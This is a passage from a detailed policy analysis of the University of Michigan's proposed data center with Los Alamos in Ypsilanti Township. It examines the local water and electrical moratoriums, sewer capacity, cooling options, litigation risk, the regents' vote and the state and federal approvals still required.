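The pause therefore does not end automatically in April 2027. U-M could argue that YCUA may issue will-serve letters and reservations after that, because one paragraph bars them only during "the 12-month moratorium period." The argument is weak because another paragraph bars preliminary and conditional approvals for as long as the moratorium lasts.

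### A supplier with township officials on its board

The township and the City of Ypsilanti established YCUA under a 1955 state law. Its five commissioners include Stumbo, who joined the board in December 2025, and Gloria Peterson, a township trustee. Both hold elected office in the township and were voting on a request from their own township board. WEMU's *YCUA Board of Commissioners approves data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous, although Commissioner Jon Ichesco had doubts about the 12-month deadline and the possible cost of litigation.

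The township is in a much stronger position on water than on electricity because the water supplier itself has declined to provide service. With electricity, the township is trying to stop DTE, a private company with a duty to serve U-M, from building. The MPSC does not regulate public water authorities, so U-M would have to take a complaint about water service to court. U-M's zoning exemption would not settle the matter, because the right to build on land does not include a right to a water connection.

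U-M has also ruled out some alternatives to YCUA service. In their July letter, Grasso and Mason said any site had to be near a municipal water system with enough capacity and have access to a sanitary sewer. They promised that the center would not use local groundwater, draw from the Huron River or discharge into it. If U-M keeps that promise, it will have trouble opening the building without YCUA.

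The water moratorium also applies beyond the township's borders, unlike the electrical one. YCUA's service area includes neighboring Augusta Township, where the developer Thor Equities proposed a $1 billion data center. Augusta Township's board had approved rezoning for the project despite strong local opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers*, but YCUA's pause could still delay it.

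### How much capacity the center would use

Township officials worry more about sewers than about drinking water. YCUA gets its drinking water from a large regional supplier but treats wastewater at its own plant. "Sewer capacity is really finite," Winters told the April meeting, adding that it would determine whether other development could go ahead.

Luther Blackburn, YCUA's executive director, estimated that the plant has 4 million to 5 million gallons a day of unused capacity. A U-M official had said the center could use up to 500,000 gallons of water a day, and a later figure for the full-size center is 650,000. Thor Equities' project could use 1 million gallons a day. The table assumes that all of this water ends up in the sewer.

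| Demand | Gallons a day | Share of 5 million spare | Share of 4 million spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-M's center, up to | 500,000 | 10% | 13% |
| U-M's center at full size | 650,000 | 13% | 16% |
| Augusta Township project | 1,000,000 | 20% | 25% |
| Augusta Township project and U-M's center | 1,500,000 | 30% | 38% |
| Augusta Township project and U-M's center at full size | 1,650,000 | 33% | 41% |

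Even on the least favorable figures, the two data centers proposed in YCUA's area would leave 2.35 million gallons a day of capacity, enough for nearly 12,000 new homes at an assumed 200 gallons a day each. On the day of YCUA's vote, Stumbo said, "Two large data centers could take our capacity just like that." That would be true of the largest data centers, which the resolution says may use up to 5 million gallons a day each, but not of these two. The Augusta Township project is now on hold, so the center's own share currently matters more than the combined share.

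The table probably exaggerates the center's effect on the treatment plant. The resolution assumes that every gallon a center uses will need treatment, but a center that cools by evaporation releases much of its water into the air. In the Wilmington proposal, the sewer reservation is half the water reservation. At that ratio, 500,000 gallons of water would produce 250,000 gallons of wastewater, or 5 to 6 percent of YCUA's spare capacity.

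However, the volume does not show how difficult the wastewater would be to treat. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so the water that a center drains from its cooling system is saltier than the water it took in. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), a professional group for the water industry, warns about this in *Cooling the Cloud* (2025), a white paper that YCUA gave its commissioners before the vote. Ordinary treatment plants remove little dissolved salt, so much of it would pass through to the river or lake that receives the treated water.

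Even with spare capacity at the plant, the pipes and pumps near Textile Road may not have room. Blackburn told Planet Detroit that several hyperscale data centers could strain YCUA's sewer lines as well as the plant. In March 2026 YCUA was seeking federal money to rehabilitate a booster pump station on Textile Road, which could matter to a large new customer there. Timing is also a problem, because a center that cools with water needs the most on hot days, when other customers use more too.

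YCUA's last wastewater master plan dates from 2018, and Blackburn says it needs an update. That is a good reason to study the system before promising capacity to anyone, but it isn't evidence of a shortage. YCUA's estimate suggests that the treatment plant could serve U-M's center.

### U-M's threat to sue

U-M made that argument before YCUA voted, in a letter delivered by hand and by email on 21 April. 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'* quotes the letter at length. Citing court precedents, U-M said that a utility may impose a moratorium only for legitimate utility reasons, such as documented capacity limits, public health problems or real difficulty in financing upgrades. It said YCUA had documented none of these. It also called the pause "pretextual and unlawfully discriminatory" because YCUA had singled out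 data centers "by label rather than by utility impact." Other customers could still connect and use the available capacity while U-M waited for the studies.

U-M's best evidence came from YCUA. According to the letter, Blackburn had confirmed in 2025 that the center's expected 200,000 gallons a day was within YCUA's capacity of 8 million to 10 million. Sean Knapp, YCUA's director of service operations, had told Planet Detroit that the center would help with overall costs by spreading them across more customers. The income would help YCUA, which had an operating loss of about $980,000 after depreciation in the seven months to March 2026, all of it on the wastewater side.

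Those assurances covered only 200,000 gallons a day, less than half of U-M's later figure, and YCUA gave them before it had to consider several centers at once. Blackburn acknowledged the change of position. Asked about the moratorium the day before the vote, he described an "evolving and fluid process" over the past year or more (Meerschaert, 2026, *YCUA Commissioners to vote on data center moratorium*).

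Blackburn would not comment on possible litigation but told 404 Media he believed YCUA had "acted lawfully and in accordance with industry best practices." The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Utility Approves Data Center Moratorium* (2026) observes that YCUA's documents do not name U-M's center as the target, which YCUA can also point out.

YCUA has some support from the 1977 *Harrison Township* case, in which Michigan judges accepted a brief moratorium on sewer connections. But that moratorium applied to all new connections. YCUA's allowed applications from a factory that wanted 500,000 gallons a day but not from a computing center that wanted 5,000. YCUA would have to show that computing centers cause special problems, such as salty or warm wastewater, and that its usual review of new customers could not deal with them.

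The AWWA white paper supports both sides. It advises utilities to study their capacity before they commit to serving data centers, which is YCUA's stated purpose. But it also says the effects depend on the site and recommends asking each developer about its cooling method, peak demand and construction schedule. That is close to U-M's request that YCUA decide through its existing technical reviews.

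The resolution's long complaint about Michigan's tax breaks for data centers weakened YCUA's case. YCUA is entitled to worry that tax breaks will attract more applicants than it can serve. But the resolution also objects that the breaks reduce revenue for local governments and schools, which has nothing to do with water or sewer capacity. U-M could cite that passage as evidence of a motive unrelated to running a utility.

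Tax breaks could make the moratorium more costly for commercial developers than for U-M. To qualify for one sales and use tax exemption, a data center must use municipal water from a system with capacity to serve it, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Agrees to Conditional Ownership of Data Center Water System*. A developer that could not get water from YCUA might lose the exemption, whereas U-M is already exempt from sales tax.

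YCUA could answer much of the discrimination charge by replacing the pause with a limit based on water use, which would apply equally to a factory and a computing center. The white paper describes such a limit in Aurora, Colorado, where thresholds range from 500 to 3,000 gallons per acre per day, depending on how much of the water the city can recover. On U-M's 124 acres, 500,000 gallons a day would be about 4,000 gallons per acre, which is above the highest threshold. Aurora has a dry climate, so YCUA would need to work out its own numbers.

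### From evaporative to closed-loop cooling

U-M may no longer need most of the water in dispute. Grasso and Mason wrote in July that U-M had planned evaporative cooling because YCUA's water was readily available, but that U-M was now "actively exploring" a closed-loop system. They said this system would "drastically reduce or eliminate" daily water use for cooling. They gave no figure in gallons and said U-M was still comparing the costs and environmental effects of both systems.

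In an evaporative system, warm water from the computers runs through cooling towers, where some of it evaporates and carries heat into the air. Evaporating a gallon removes roughly 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. If the center drew 50 MW and shed all its heat this way, it would evaporate about 480,000 gallons a day, close to U-M's figure of 500,000. At 100 MW it would evaporate about 960,000. The figure for the full-size center is only 650,000, so either the center would shed some heat without evaporation or the figure is an average that a hot day could exceed. YCUA needs to know which, because its pipes have to handle the day of highest water use.

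A closed-loop cooling system recirculates the same water, so it needs little new water after the first filling. Fans blow outdoor air across coils to remove the heat, and on hot days the system may also need chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Michigan's cool climate allows outdoor air to provide more of the cooling for much of the year. The developers of the much larger data center in Saline Township plan a cooling system that would keep daily water use close to an office building's.

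The disadvantage of closed-loop cooling is the extra electricity for fans and chillers. If it added 5 percent to the center's demand at full size, that would be another 5 MW, half the margin between U-M's planned maximum and the substation's reported capacity. Generating that electricity would offset some of the water savings, since many power plants use water for cooling. The AWWA paper cites a study that attributes about three-quarters of data centers' water consumption to their electricity supply.

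Using reclaimed wastewater would be another way to save drinking water without giving up evaporative cooling. Loudoun Water, a utility in Virginia, pipes treated wastewater to nearby data centers, although it expects demand to exceed the supply. For U-M to do the same in Ypsilanti Township, YCUA, which runs the treatment plant, would have to commit to new pipes, and the moratorium forbids it from making that commitment.

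Closed-loop cooling would not exempt U-M from the moratorium either, because the center would still need a sewer connection and water for sinks, toilets and fire protection. U-M expects up to about 250 permanent research and technical jobs there. At an assumed 15 gallons per worker per day, the staff would use less than 4,000 gallons a day, under a tenth of 1 percent of YCUA's spare capacity. The resolution applies to a connection that small just as it would to one for 500,000 gallons a day.

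However, the moratorium would be much harder to justify if U-M adopted closed-loop cooling. The computing center would then need only about as much water as an ordinary office building, so YCUA could hardly refuse service for lack of capacity, and there would be little salty cooling water to treat. Refusing service would support U-M's claim that YCUA objects to the label. The township could still count the change as a partial success, because it would address residents' main concern about water. U-M has not said that the moratorium prompted it to reconsider, but it announced the new approach less than three months after YCUA's vote.

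### Progress on the studies

The latest public account of the studies is from May 2026, when Blackburn told 404 Media that YCUA's staff were working on a request for proposals from consultants. YCUA would then have to choose a firm and give it time to do the work, and the resolution also calls for peer review and public comment. The resolution requires quarterly updates, so YCUA should have given at least two by the end of October.

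If U-M commits to closed-loop cooling, YCUA could finish the parts of the studies that concern the center fairly quickly, since it would be checking a small connection and the local pipes. Studying every data center that might want service would take longer. The moratorium continues until all six studies are complete, so YCUA can prolong it without another vote by working slowly. That gives the township more time, but a judge would have more reason to doubt the moratorium's purpose if YCUA had made little progress on the studies meant to end it.

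## What the moratorium can delay, and the approvals still needed

If the township extends neither moratorium, they probably won't delay U-M. The electrical moratorium expires in February 2027, and U-M does not plan to start building until late that year. The water moratorium could last longer, but contractors can put up most of a building before it has a permanent water connection. State and federal agencies, the legislature and the new governor could all delay the center longer than the township can.

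### The pauses and the construction schedule

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2027 | Electrical moratorium expires |
| March 2027 | U-M expects to finish site studies and site design |
| 22 April 2027 | Earliest end of the water moratorium |
| January–July 2027 | U-M finalizes the construction design and begins procurement |
| Late 2027 | Construction begins |
| 2030 or 2031 | Center opens |

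The electrical moratorium expires about a month before U-M expects to finish designing the site. DTE can hardly complete its plans for the substation until U-M has decided where the building goes, so it would probably not have been ready to build during the pause anyway. The pause overlaps with the first six weeks of U-M's scheduled procurement period but does not stop U-M from hiring contractors or buying materials.

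A second 180-day period would end on 13 August 2027, before construction is due to begin. A third would overlap with the start of construction, lasting until 9 February 2028, but would bring the pause to 540 days. Michigan State University expects courts to become skeptical of a pause after a year. Even a 540-day pause would not stop work on the building, because the moratorium covers utility equipment and contractors can use temporary power. U-M does not need the substation until it starts installing and testing the computers.

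The township could delay the opening if DTE put off ordering transformers. In recent years, utilities have often waited two to four years for large ones. Suppose delivery takes three years, DTE needs six months to install and test the equipment, and U-M needs another six months to get the computers running. DTE would then have to order four years before the opening. It could wait until fall 2027 for an opening in fall 2031, the date WEMU reports, but an opening at the end of 2030 would require ordering by the end of 2026, during the moratorium.

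The moratorium does not forbid DTE from ordering equipment, and a utility of its size could probably use standard transformers elsewhere if the project fell through. But a buyer has to specify a quiet transformer in advance, so DTE might prefer to wait until it knows the township's noise limit. If it ordered in August 2027 instead of January, and the transformers were the last thing to be ready, the center could open seven months late. Permanent rules would give DTE more reason to wait than a pause that is about to expire.

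The water moratorium lasts until YCUA finishes its six studies, so it has no fixed end date. U-M could begin construction without a promise of service, but it would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a building it might not be able to open on time. A cautious university would want a written commitment from YCUA before signing the largest contracts.

A six-month delay would also add about $16 million to the $785 million construction budget the regents have approved, assuming construction costs rise 4 percent a year. That is about three times what U-M has offered for community projects, but only 2 percent of the budget.

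Reports that U-M broke ground in 2026 are wrong. U-M said on 30 October that it had not broken ground, according to *Ypsilanti Township data center site is 'highly archaeologically sensitive'* (Smotrich-Barr, 2026). The reports may come from an older schedule still listed on Baxtel, an online directory of data centers, which describes construction as "slated to begin in 2026."

### The regents' vote

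The regents voted 7 to 1 on 19 November 2026 to approve up to $785 million in construction costs, Allnutt reports. That amount probably includes the $450 million for an initial phase. The remaining $465 million of the $1.25 billion budget would have to pay for the computers and everything else outside the construction contracts.

The motion allows U-M to seek bids and approve construction contracts, according to WEMU. University officials can therefore probably start building without another vote, unless the cost exceeds the approved amount. That makes it harder for opponents to stop the project through the board, because a regent would have to persuade colleagues to reopen a decision they had already made.

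Truthout reports that Robert Hewlett, U-M's chief financial officer, had asked for the approval, arguing that the partnership would create economic opportunities for the state. WXYZ quotes Regent Sarah Hubbard as saying that a project of this size has to be built with a community. That is hard to reconcile with her vote to approve the center despite the township's unanimous opposition.

Paul Brown cast the only no vote. He had opposed the Textile Road site since U-M chose it in August. In WEMU's *U-M Regent Paul Brown opposes building Los Alamos facility on Huron River* (2026), he objected to building on the riverbank and to building without the community's support. He said university officials should visit the neighbors at home, answer every question, and look for another site if the neighbors still objected. In a statement that Giella quotes, he said the way U-M was forcing the project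 on residents "looks like environmental racism."

Brown objects to the location and the process, and has not based his objection on nuclear weapons research. In FOX 2's *University of Michigan Regent calls for pause of proposed data center* (2026), he says he supports university developments with health, educational, economic and social benefits if U-M works closely with the local community. His approach would in effect give neighbors the veto that zoning law does not. U-M could answer that a public university would struggle to build anything unpopular on those terms. But this project gives neighbors unusually little in return, since U-M pays no property tax and would use only a tenth of the computing.

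At the township's panel that evening, environmental and social justice advocates discussed the center's possible effects. Stumbo told CBS News that the township would continue to fight. Courtney Brady, who lives about two miles from the site, accused the regents of rushing the vote before new members arrived. FOX 2 Detroit reported that Stumbo had wanted the regents to wait until Jocelyn Benson became governor.

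Waiting for the new regents would probably not have changed the result. Brown and Amir Makled, both Democrats, won the two seats on the ballot on 3 November. The membership list in The Arab American News' *Amir Makled and Shereef Akeel win seats on U-M and WSU boards* (2026) shows that only one seat changes hands in January 2027, so six of the seven regents who approved the center will still be there. Even if Makled joins Brown, they will need three of those six to change their minds to get a majority on the eight-member board. Makled said after his victory that universities "must answer to the people," which may encourage the township but does not commit him to a vote.

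Brown received 27.2 percent of the vote and Makled 25.5 percent, according to WEMU's *Democrats Paul Brown and Amir Makled elected to U-M Board of Regents* (2026). Brown's opposition to the center evidently did not prevent his reelection. He may have finished ahead of Makled more because he was the incumbent than because of anything he said about Ypsilanti Township.

U-M's new president, C. Cybele Raver, was due to begin a five-year term on 1 December, according to CBS News' *University of Michigan regents confirm C. Cybele Raver as university's next president* (2026). The president has no vote on the board but runs the university, so she could slow the project or reopen talks with the township. She also inherits Grasso's promise of $5 million. Giella reports that U-M would spread the money over five years and across the greater Ypsilanti area, so the township might have to share about $1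 million a year with the neighboring city.

### The decisions still open

The regents' approval does not replace the approvals that U-M and DTE need from others.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland and stormwater permits | EGLE | Could U-M avoid or reduce the damage? |
| Response to archaeological findings | U-M, after consulting the state preservation office and tribes | Are there graves or artifacts where U-M wants to dig? |
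| Federal environmental and historic reviews | NNSA, if its role requires them | What would the project harm, and are there alternatives? |
| Substation location | The township, if its zoning applies | Does the substation fit the surrounding land? |
| Water and sewer service | YCUA | Is there enough capacity? |
| Special electricity contract, if DTE and U-M propose one | MPSC | Would U-M cover the cost of its service? |
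| $100 million state grant | The Michigan Strategic Fund, unless the legislature cancels the grant | Does the project still match the award? |

### EGLE's permits

U-M is exempt from zoning but still needs state environmental permits. In the July letter to Dingell, Grasso and Mason wrote that EGLE, the state environmental department, must review and permit all stormwater management and wetland protections.

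To fill a wetland, U-M would normally apply to EGLE, because Michigan has run most of the federal wetland permit program itself since 1984. In most other states, builders apply to the US Army Corps of Engineers. EGLE would have to decide whether the work is in the public interest. Because a computing center does not need to be in a wetland, U-M would also have to show that it has no feasible and prudent alternative, such as moving the building or using another site.

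The township could point to Willow Run as the alternative, but this would be awkward because its resolution opposed the center there too. U-M could reply that it studied Willow Run for more than a year and found contamination and ownership problems.

U-M can largely avoid the argument by keeping its buildings out of wetlands. Its plan to preserve 80 percent of the 124 acres leaves about 25 acres for construction, and the purchase price suggests that about 80 acres are suitable for development. The buildings would cover less than 7 acres even if they had only one floor. The substation and its power lines could be harder to place because they have to connect to the existing transmission line.

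EGLE normally has 90 days to decide after it receives a complete application, or after a public hearing if it holds one. If U-M applied in April 2027, it could have an answer by early fall. The permit could delay construction if the application was incomplete or EGLE asked for a different layout. EGLE cannot refuse a permit on the grounds that LANL would use the computers for weapons research.

The township could also sue under the Michigan Environmental Protection Act, a 1970 law that lets anyone ask a court to prevent the pollution or destruction of natural resources. If the township showed that serious harm was likely, U-M would have to prove that it had no feasible and prudent alternative. Courts have been reluctant to treat the loss of ordinary trees as serious enough, so the township would need evidence of likely harm to something less common, such as a high-quality wetland or a rare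 species. U-M's ecological study, due by March, may provide that evidence or rule out such harm.

U-M may also need an air permit from EGLE for backup generators supplying about 10 MW at full size. Michigan exempts engines with up to roughly 1 MW of electrical output, but U-M would probably use larger ones. The permit may have become easier to obtain. The US Environmental Protection Agency now says Washtenaw County meets the federal limit on ground-level ozone, according to Dunn (2026) in *The Washtenaw Weekly*. Nitrogen oxides from engines help form ozone, and the rules for large new sources are stricter in areas that exceed the limit.

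### The archaeological review

In September 2026, Rob Green, U-M's project director, asked the State Historic Preservation Office how to investigate residents' claims that the site contained Native American burial grounds. Scott Slagor, who manages the office's cultural resource protection, replied that the area around the Huron River was "highly archaeologically sensitive" and that an adjacent property included a recorded cemetery. "You absolutely do not want to hit remains during construction," he wrote. Winters gave the emails to Michigan Public, which published Smotrich-Barr's report on them.

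Slagor was giving general guidance and his office had not assessed the site, but he said that building on undeveloped land made a discovery more likely. This supports the township's original argument for Willow Run, where earlier construction had disturbed much of the ground. It also casts doubt on U-M's 2024 statement to the regents that the first 20 acres had no known historical significance, which may have meant only that nobody had looked for any.

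U-M said in October that a preliminary search had found no evidence of artifacts or culturally sensitive materials. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the search relied on surveys that were not archaeological, and old graves often leave no trace on the surface. The state shares its records of archaeological sites only with federally qualified archaeologists, so Green could not have checked them himself. U-M has since said it is hiring a qualified archaeologist and contacting tribes.

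An archaeologist would normally start with those records, then walk the site looking for artifacts. On wooded land, the next step is to dig small test holes at regular intervals and sift the soil. At a common spacing of 15 meters, the roughly 45 acres for the buildings and substation would need about 800 holes, or about 18 per acre. A small crew could dig them in several weeks, but frozen ground makes the work difficult in winter. U-M plans to finish its studies by March 2027, which leaves little time for digging in good conditions. Near the river, floods may also have buried older surfaces too deep for ordinary test holes to reach.

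The United Tribes of Michigan, an organization of tribal governments, passed a resolution in October supporting the township. Giella quotes its statement that the area "includes many sites of burials" and that tribes used it for travel by river and trail. The organization asked U-M to consult it about the center and raised concerns about noise, water and electricity. The township board passed its own resolution that month, and both bodies urged U-M to delay construction until it had completed detailed archaeological assessments.

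U-M has already agreed to an assessment, so a township lawsuit over burials would have to argue that the assessment was not thorough enough or that U-M did not wait for the results. Winters told Smotrich-Barr that he did not trust U-M to do a careful assessment before starting construction. The township could address this by asking U-M to let tribal representatives observe the fieldwork and to have a second archaeologist review the methods. U-M would have reason to keep the exact locations of any graves confidential, because publishing them could attract looters.

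The state preservation office can advise U-M but cannot veto the project. Finding human remains would still stop work around them, because Michigan law makes it a crime to dig up a grave without authority. EGLE must also consider effects on historic and cultural values when it decides on a wetland permit. U-M could probably move a building away from a few graves on the 144-acre site, but a burial ground across the buildable land could make the site unusable.

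### Whether LANL's role requires federal review

Two federal laws could require a wider study. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must examine the environmental effects of their major actions, and the alternatives, before deciding. Under Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act, they must consider effects on historic places, including important archaeological sites, when they fund, permit or carry out a project. Section 106 also requires them to consult the state preservation office and any tribes that attach religious or cultural importance to the affected places.

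Both laws apply to federal agencies, so U-M's decision to build on its own land does not trigger them, but a decision by NNSA to pay for part of the building or lease space in it could. In their 21 answers to Dingell in July, Grasso and Mason mentioned EGLE's permits but no federal environmental review. In September, Dingell asked U-M what legal authority there is for LANL's proposed contribution, according to Truthout. The answer would help determine which federal decisions are still to come.

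Because LANL has committed no money, NNSA may not yet have made a decision that a court could review. Opponents can argue that LANL has been a partner from the start in a building designed mostly for its use, and that its "indirect" contribution to the design already makes the project partly federal. That argument has some force, but agencies may generally do preliminary planning before they finish an environmental review. Since 2023 the environmental law has also excluded projects with no or minimal federal funding or involvement.

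The scope of the review could therefore depend on when NNSA signs a lease. If it signed before construction began, the review could cover the effects of the building itself and consider alternative sites. Federal law gives agencies one year for a shorter environmental assessment and two years for a full impact statement, and they can extend both deadlines. A full statement started in early 2027 could delay construction until 2029. If NNSA waited until the building was finished, it could describe its decision as renting existing space, which might need little study.

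Waiting to sign a lease with NNSA would let U-M avoid a federal review, but it would be financially riskier because U-M would be borrowing for a building without a committed tenant. A signed lease would reassure lenders but give opponents a federal decision to challenge. U-M could not safely destroy an archaeological site before bringing in NNSA, because the preservation law generally bars agencies from helping an applicant who deliberately damages a historic place to avoid review.

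Neither law would let the township veto the center. An agency that has studied the harm properly can still go ahead, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to give agencies considerable freedom in deciding what to study. The township would gain information and a formal chance to comment, and it might gain more time than any extension of its moratorium would provide.

### The $100 million state grant

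The Michigan Economic Development Corporation, the state's business development agency, has allocated the $100 million, according to Truthout. The money would come from the Strategic Site Readiness Program, which pays to prepare land for large projects.

The change of site plan could complicate the agreement the state must sign before it releases the money. Dingell's June questions quote a December 2024 memo that describes a 20-acre property. The memo was written to the board of the Michigan Strategic Fund, the state body behind the program. The board could reasonably ask U-M for an updated description of the 144-acre site.

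Jimmie Wilson's bill to cancel the grant will expire at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. *Lawmakers introduce bill to cancel $100 million University of Michigan data center* (Allnutt) reports Wilson's complaint that U-M was unwilling to offer community benefits or consider another site. The complaint about the site was already doubtful when he introduced the bill in December 2025, because U-M's timeline shows it was studying Willow Run from August 2025 to January 2026. The $5 million offer has since weakened the complaint about community benefits.

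A new legislature could take up the idea in 2027. The governor also appoints most of the Strategic Fund's board, so Benson will gradually gain influence over the program. Canceling the grant probably wouldn't stop the center, because the grant covers so little of the center's budget.

### Benson's data center moratorium

Benson announced her support for a statewide moratorium in June 2026, during her campaign for governor. She also endorsed seven regulatory bills from Senate Democrats but thought they did not go far enough (Briscoe, 2026, *Benson supports statewide moratorium on new data centers*). She proposed banning data centers that misuse the state's fresh water, creating a public database of planned projects and giving the MPSC more oversight of rate increases. In November, Michigan Public described the moratorium as a pause until the state has environmental, energy and transparency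 rules for developers. The outgoing governor, Gretchen Whitmer, has generally supported data centers.

Benson's June proposals concern water, electricity rates and public notice, and do not specify whether the moratorium would cover U-M's center. The legislature would have to define a data center and decide what to pause. Barring local governments from approving data centers would not affect U-M, which needs no local zoning approval, but a law that stopped state agencies from issuing permits could affect the center through EGLE's wetland and stormwater decisions. Such a law would also be easier to defend against U-M's claim of constitutional independence than an order to the regents not to build, because U-M already accepts that it needs EGLE's permits.

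Benson takes office on 1 January 2027, but she probably cannot impose such a pause alone. She could ask EGLE to examine the project closely, but the department would still have to follow the permit laws and their deadlines. She has no direct control over the regents, since voters elect them and the governor only fills vacancies.

Timing is another obstacle. Under Michigan's constitution, a new law takes effect 90 days after the end of the year's legislative session unless two-thirds of each house votes to start it sooner. A moratorium that passed by a simple majority in 2027 would probably take effect in late March 2028. U-M plans to begin construction before then, and could argue that its center was no longer a "new" data center. For the moratorium to affect the project, Benson would need a two-thirds majority, a law that expressly covered projects under construction, or a delay in U-M's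 schedule.

Even a few months' delay could therefore matter. If a permit, a transformer order or an archaeological survey delayed the start of construction from late 2027 to spring 2028, a state moratorium could take effect before U-M broke ground. The township's electrical moratorium could contribute to such a delay, but only if the board extended it or used the time to write rules that changed DTE's plans.

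Congress is less likely to act in time. In the week before 4 December, Dingell introduced a data center "bill of rights" that would set federal regulations, according to Dunn. The bill will almost certainly expire within weeks, when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.
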